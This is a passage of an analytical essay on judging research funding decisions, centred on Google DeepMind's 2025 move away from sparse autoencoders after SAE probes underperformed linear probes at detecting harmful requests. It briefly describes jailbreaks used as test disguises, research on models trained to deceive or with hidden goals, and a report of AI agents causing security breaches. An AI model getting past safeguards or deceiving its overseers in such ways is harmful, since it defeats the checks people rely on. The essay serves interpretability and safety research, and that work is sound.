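3. Was the change proportionate to the evidence?
4. Would the opposite result have moved resources the other way?
5. Did informed people with nothing to gain respond in the same way?

### How each test can mislead

Asking what someone knew at the time protects them from being judged in hindsight, but it is too lenient on people who avoided finding out. A foundation that likes an agenda might decline to read a draft study that criticises it, and could then truthfully claim that it had no evidence against the agenda when it renewed the grant. We should also ask what it could easily have learned. However, outsiders may wrongly accuse a funder of acting without evidence when its evidence was confidential.

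Whether evidence bears on an agenda's promise depends on the agenda's goal, which its supporters can redescribe after a failure. If they promised a deception detector and the detector fails, they may say that they only ever wanted to understand neural networks. What they wrote before the test is a better guide to the goal. It is also easy to dismiss relevant evidence that reveals no flaw in the agenda, such as a cheap new rival that makes it less worth pursuing.

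Whether a funder's update was proportionate to the evidence is hard to judge from a budget, because an agenda that was only just ahead of a rival can lose its whole grant after a slightly disappointing result. The funder may also have seen several disappointing results when outsiders noticed only the last one.

If a funder would have dropped an agenda whatever an experiment showed, the result wasn't its reason for doing so. But good and bad results don't have to change an estimate by the same amount. Suppose a team gives its tool a 40% chance of being worth developing, and expects it to fail a difficult test 80% of the time. If failure would lower the team's estimate to 35%, success has to raise it to 60%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average 40% (0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 60%). It is hard to know how a team or funder would have responded to the opposite result,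 because nobody observes that result. A team that already spends all its time on an agenda also can't respond to good news by spending more. The best evidence is a written commitment, made before the experiment, to what the team or funder will do after each result.

The people who know most about an agenda usually work on it or on a rival, and those with nothing to gain may not know enough to judge an update. Informed people may agree because they copied each other or feared for their reputations, as some scientists seem to after a fraud in their field. They may also disagree because they want different things from the research.

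### Moving first and being right

These tests are separate from the question of who moved first. If a foundation stops funding a deception detector, there are four possibilities.

| | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Moves first | Reads a confidential draft, checks the experiments and ends its grants before the study comes out | Ends its grants after hearing a rumour that the detector failed |
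| Moves second | Waits for another laboratory to repeat the experiment, then ends its grants | Ends its grants because another foundation did, without asking why |

If the rumour turns out to be true, the foundation that believed it will seem as far-sighted as the one that read the draft, and the one that waited for a second experiment may seem slow or timid. A foundation that waits keeps paying for the detector in the meantime, but waiting is worthwhile if the second experiment has a good chance of changing the decision. Copying another foundation can also be justified if the one copying has no better evidence of its own and knows that the other reviews research carefully.

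### Google DeepMind's experiment with sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced it was giving less priority to fundamental research on SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the experiment behind the decision in unusual detail.

When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. An SAE approximates each list, x, as a sum of directions:

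x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training finds the directions (the d's), and each z is the strength of one direction in a particular piece of text. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing x accurately while keeping nearly all the z's at zero. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, will then correspond to a concept people can recognise, such as legal language. But nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to compare the features with.

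The DeepMind team therefore tried SAEs on a practical task, detecting requests for harmful help. The standard tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high. The team compared this probe with ones that could use only one or a few SAE features. It expected the SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts is less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

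To make the task difficult, the team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. One jailbreak was an instruction to play a character in a coming-of-age show. The team also made some harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking only how many words an alarming sentence contained. It trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others that came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

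Given one harmful and one harmless request from the unfamiliar set, the linear probe would score the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. A probe with a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training examples well. A probe with around 20 features could, and it also did well on new examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected SAEs to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. SAEs also seemed to discard useful information, since a linear probe did worse on the SAE's approximation of the activations than on the activations themselves.

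SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the training data. Their features showed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe might have learned to detect question marks. The team removed such patterns before the comparison, which made it slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe also benefited from the cleaned data.

### Was one failed experiment enough?

The team called its results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and also cited negative results from other projects. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had found no consistent benefit from adding SAEs to other probing methods. Other groups had reported disappointing results from using SAEs to make models forget information or to steer their behaviour. Most of the clear successes involved narrow or contrived tasks. The team thought that if SAEs were a big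 step forward, good uses for them shouldn't be so hard to find.

Several weak results can justify a change that none of them would justify alone. Suppose the team initially saw a 50% chance that SAEs would transform interpretability, and each negative result was 1.5 times as likely if they would not. One negative result would lower the chance to 40%, and four independent ones would lower it to about 16%.

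These results weren't fully independent, however. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda signed the DeepMind post and also wrote the probing paper with three others, and both projects used DeepMind's published SAEs on versions of the same model. If we count those two results as one, the chance falls only to about 23%. That is still a large change, but the team's many failures were weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures would have been.

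The change of plan was also moderate. The team kept SAEs as a tool and thought others should continue to study them, particularly their limitations. It said it might return to them if someone made progress on their main problems or it found an especially promising direction. It also speculated that the field had invested somewhat too much in SAEs. That claim needs more evidence than the team's own decision does, because it depends on how much everyone else was spending and what else they could have done.

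There is some evidence that a better result would have changed the decision. Smith and colleagues wrote that if SAEs had beaten the linear probe, or come close to it while working differently, the team would have taken this as a sign that SAEs deserved more work. They wrote this after the experiment, so it isn't a prior commitment. But the team had put a lot of effort into SAEs and published a large collection of them, so it had reasons to want them to succeed. Before accepting that its SAEs had lost to the probe, the team also tried to improve them by continuing their training and by training new ones from scratch on conversations.

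### Did the experiment test what SAEs are for?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs in his own work, argued that the experiment did not test the main claims made for SAEs. Researchers originally hoped that SAEs would split a model's activations completely into clear concepts. He thought that even an SAE that did this perfectly might not produce better probes. In his view, the team had tested whether a classifier performs better on unfamiliar data when it depends on only a few concepts, which isn't specifically a claim about SAEs.

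How much the failure matters depends on how likely a good SAE was to win. Suppose the team gives its SAEs a 50% chance of being good. If good SAEs would beat a linear probe 60% of the time and bad ones 20%, a loss lowers that chance to 33%. If good SAEs would win only 30% of the time and bad ones still 20%, a loss lowers it only to about 47%. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind partly conceded the point, writing that they had become much less sure that even the best possible SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. "Harmful intent", for example, may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts.

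Nanda replied that the experiment was only one of his reasons. Failures on other tasks and technical flaws in SAEs, such as missing features, had also influenced him. He added that if the reason to work on SAEs is that they are useful in practice, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy if SAEs had done slightly worse than the linear probe, but he took the large gap as a sign that they hadn't found the right concepts. He acknowledged that members of his team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

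I think of the dispute as being about two separate questions.

Marks was right that the experiment provides little evidence about whether SAEs can find a model's true concepts. But it clearly matters to whether DeepMind should have kept working on them, because a tool that needed fewer resources did better at a job the team wanted done.

Marks also argued that some of the evidence counted against interpretability in general, because if a method that involves no understanding of a model beats an SAE, interpretability is less necessary than people thought. He put most linear probes in this category, since a researcher can use one as a classifier without asking what its weights mean. He applied the same standard to his own research. In a game where teams had to discover a model's hidden goal, searching the training data by meaning had turned out to be a good alternative to SAEs.

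Arthur Conmy, another member of the DeepMind team, replied that he had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly and had moved mostly to other work. The team stayed in the field. It planned to compare versions of a model to see what training had changed, to study models deliberately trained to deceive, and to interpret models that reason at length before answering. If Marks was right, the results were also a reason to compare these new projects with simple alternatives from the start.

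Marks did agree that some people had a lot to reconsider. Many researchers had hoped to make AI safe by listing everything a model represents, which requires a complete and very accurate account of its activations. He had never relied on that hope, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. Two informed people could therefore read the same results and reasonably change their minds by different amounts.

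### What other studies found

The probing study covered far more tasks than DeepMind's experiment. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets and made the problems harder in four ways, including providing very few examples and mislabeling some of them. They first chose the best of several standard methods for each problem, then added SAE probes to the options and chose again. If SAEs were useful, the second choice should have done better, but it didn't consistently.

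*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results kept disappearing. When SAE probes could use information from a whole passage instead of its last word or word fragment, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the standard probes could do the same. The two lead authors wrote that they had "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes their negative result more credible. A commenter objected, much as Marks had, that even an ideal SAE might fail this kind of test. Another replied that the results mattered little to anyone who wanted SAEs only for discovering unexpected features, but were bad news for anyone who hoped SAEs would be more widely useful.

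In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a later study from outside DeepMind, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, because no list of true concepts existed to check SAEs against. About 20 features were active at a time, and the researchers trained four types of SAE to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. These three included the type in DeepMind's published collection. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% in a simpler version where every feature was equally common.

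Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a real model did almost as well as normal ones on the usual measures even when their directions were forced to stay close to random starting values. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.69 for probing, compared with 0.72. High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found real concepts, and some of the earlier enthusiasm for SAEs probably rested on such scores.

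Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs. They have designed their own SAE, so they may benefit a little if existing types look bad, though they declare no competing interests. Their study makes it more likely that DeepMind's decision was correct, but it can't show that the decision was justified in March 2025, because DeepMind's team didn't have the study then.

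Some results were more favourable. Researchers at Anthropic found that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse. A newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, had reduced some known flaws, and Smith and colleagues themselves called it an optimistic sign. Marks had used SAEs to stop a classifier from relying on gender to guess people's occupations, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, but he still thought the approach could help where no such shortcut exists.

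In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, an open collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. This isn't necessarily a reversal, because building tools for other researchers is different from trying to invent better SAEs, and the team had said it would keep SAEs in its toolkit. Someone who measured the team's shift by counting published SAEs could easily conclude that it had never happened.

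Judging by the public evidence, DeepMind's team moved away from SAEs early and was probably justified. A researcher elsewhere who abandoned them just because DeepMind did would have had a weaker case, especially if she wanted to use them to discover unexpected features, which even DeepMind's team thought they might be good for.

### Did money leave interpretability?

Investors put more money into interpretability over the next two years. Goodfire, a startup that develops interpretability tools, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Goodfire, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*).

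OpenAI became interested in Goodfire after its own agents caused security breaches that summer. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand what had gone wrong. The companies didn't agree on a sale. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers.

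These investments don't contradict DeepMind's decision, because the investors backed a company, not a particular method. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, had responded to DeepMind's announcement by saying his team was attached to the goal of interpreting models, not to the details of the method. The investments are also weak evidence that interpretability works. After a serious incident, AI companies will pay more for any chance of understanding their models, even if the tools are no better than before. Interpretability can become more worth pursuing because the problem is more urgent.

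Philanthropic money came with stricter conditions. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for interpretability research on deception in language models, and said that good results might lead to a much larger investment. It wanted tools that outperform methods with no access to a model's internal workings. It excluded research on how to train SAEs unless the researchers also tested whether their changes helped to monitor or steer models. DeepMind's team had recommended much the same change of emphasis a year earlier. The team may have influenced Schmidt Sciences, or Schmidt Sciences may have drawn its own conclusions from the same studies.

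Schmidt Sciences also described supervised probing, which includes linear probes, as an interpretability technique and as the best available method for detecting deception. DeepMind's experiment was a success for interpretability under that definition, because a tool that reads a model's activations did extremely well, but a defeat under Marks's. A funder's view of whether the field deserves more money may therefore depend on what the funder counts as interpretability.

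The two kinds of funding aren't entirely separate. Eric Schmidt also invested in Goodfire in 2026, so his investment and the foundation's call may not be independent endorsements.

### When a laboratory produces the evidence and holds the budget

At Google DeepMind, the same people ran the experiment, interpreted it and decided what their team would do next, so they understood the result better than an outside funder would have and could act on it immediately. They also had less reason to hide a failure than a nonprofit whose grant depends on SAEs, since they could move to another project without losing their salaries.

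But the team had information that outsiders didn't. Part of its unfamiliar test data came from an internal set of conversations, and it presumably knew how much computing its SAEs had used, which other experiments had failed and how its new projects were going. Outsiders could repeat much of the experiment, because the model, the original SAEs and most of the datasets are public. They would find it much harder to check whether the new projects were a better use of the team's time, which the decision also depended on.

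A commercial motive could have produced the same decision. A company that serves a model to millions of people wants a cheap way to detect harmful requests, and linear probes cost very little to run, while SAEs are expensive to train. A manager who cared only about the product might therefore have preferred probes whatever the experiment had shown about SAEs. But cost is also a legitimate consideration in deciding what research to pursue, so a preference for the cheaper tool doesn't show whether the motive was commercial or scientific.

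The two motives would lead to different decisions if SAEs were expensive and useless for current products but likely to expose deception in future models. A team concerned with safety would keep working on them, and a purely commercial one would stop. DeepMind's plan to study deliberately deceptive models is some evidence against a purely commercial motive, because that work has little immediate use in products. Its plan to interpret reasoning models fits either motive. There is no public evidence that commercial pressure caused the decision, but a published account of the research couldn't rule it out.

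Commercial interests can also affect which results outsiders see. A company loses little by publishing the failure of a method it has stopped using, but it may want to keep a successful one to itself. Suppose half of a laboratory's experiments with SAEs succeed, and the laboratory publishes every failure but only half of the successes. Outsiders will see two failures for every success, and may abandon a method that works half the time. DeepMind's team did publish its success with linear probes, so it wasn't reporting only failures.

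Outside experts with access to a laboratory's internal evidence could help judge whether an update was justified. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations that would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can get access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what they evaluate. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish findings. It will see far more than most outsiders, but it sells interpretability tools and had recently discussed a sale to OpenAI, so it has a strong financial interest in what it finds. An assessor with no such interest could check Goodfire's conclusions if OpenAI gave it the same access.
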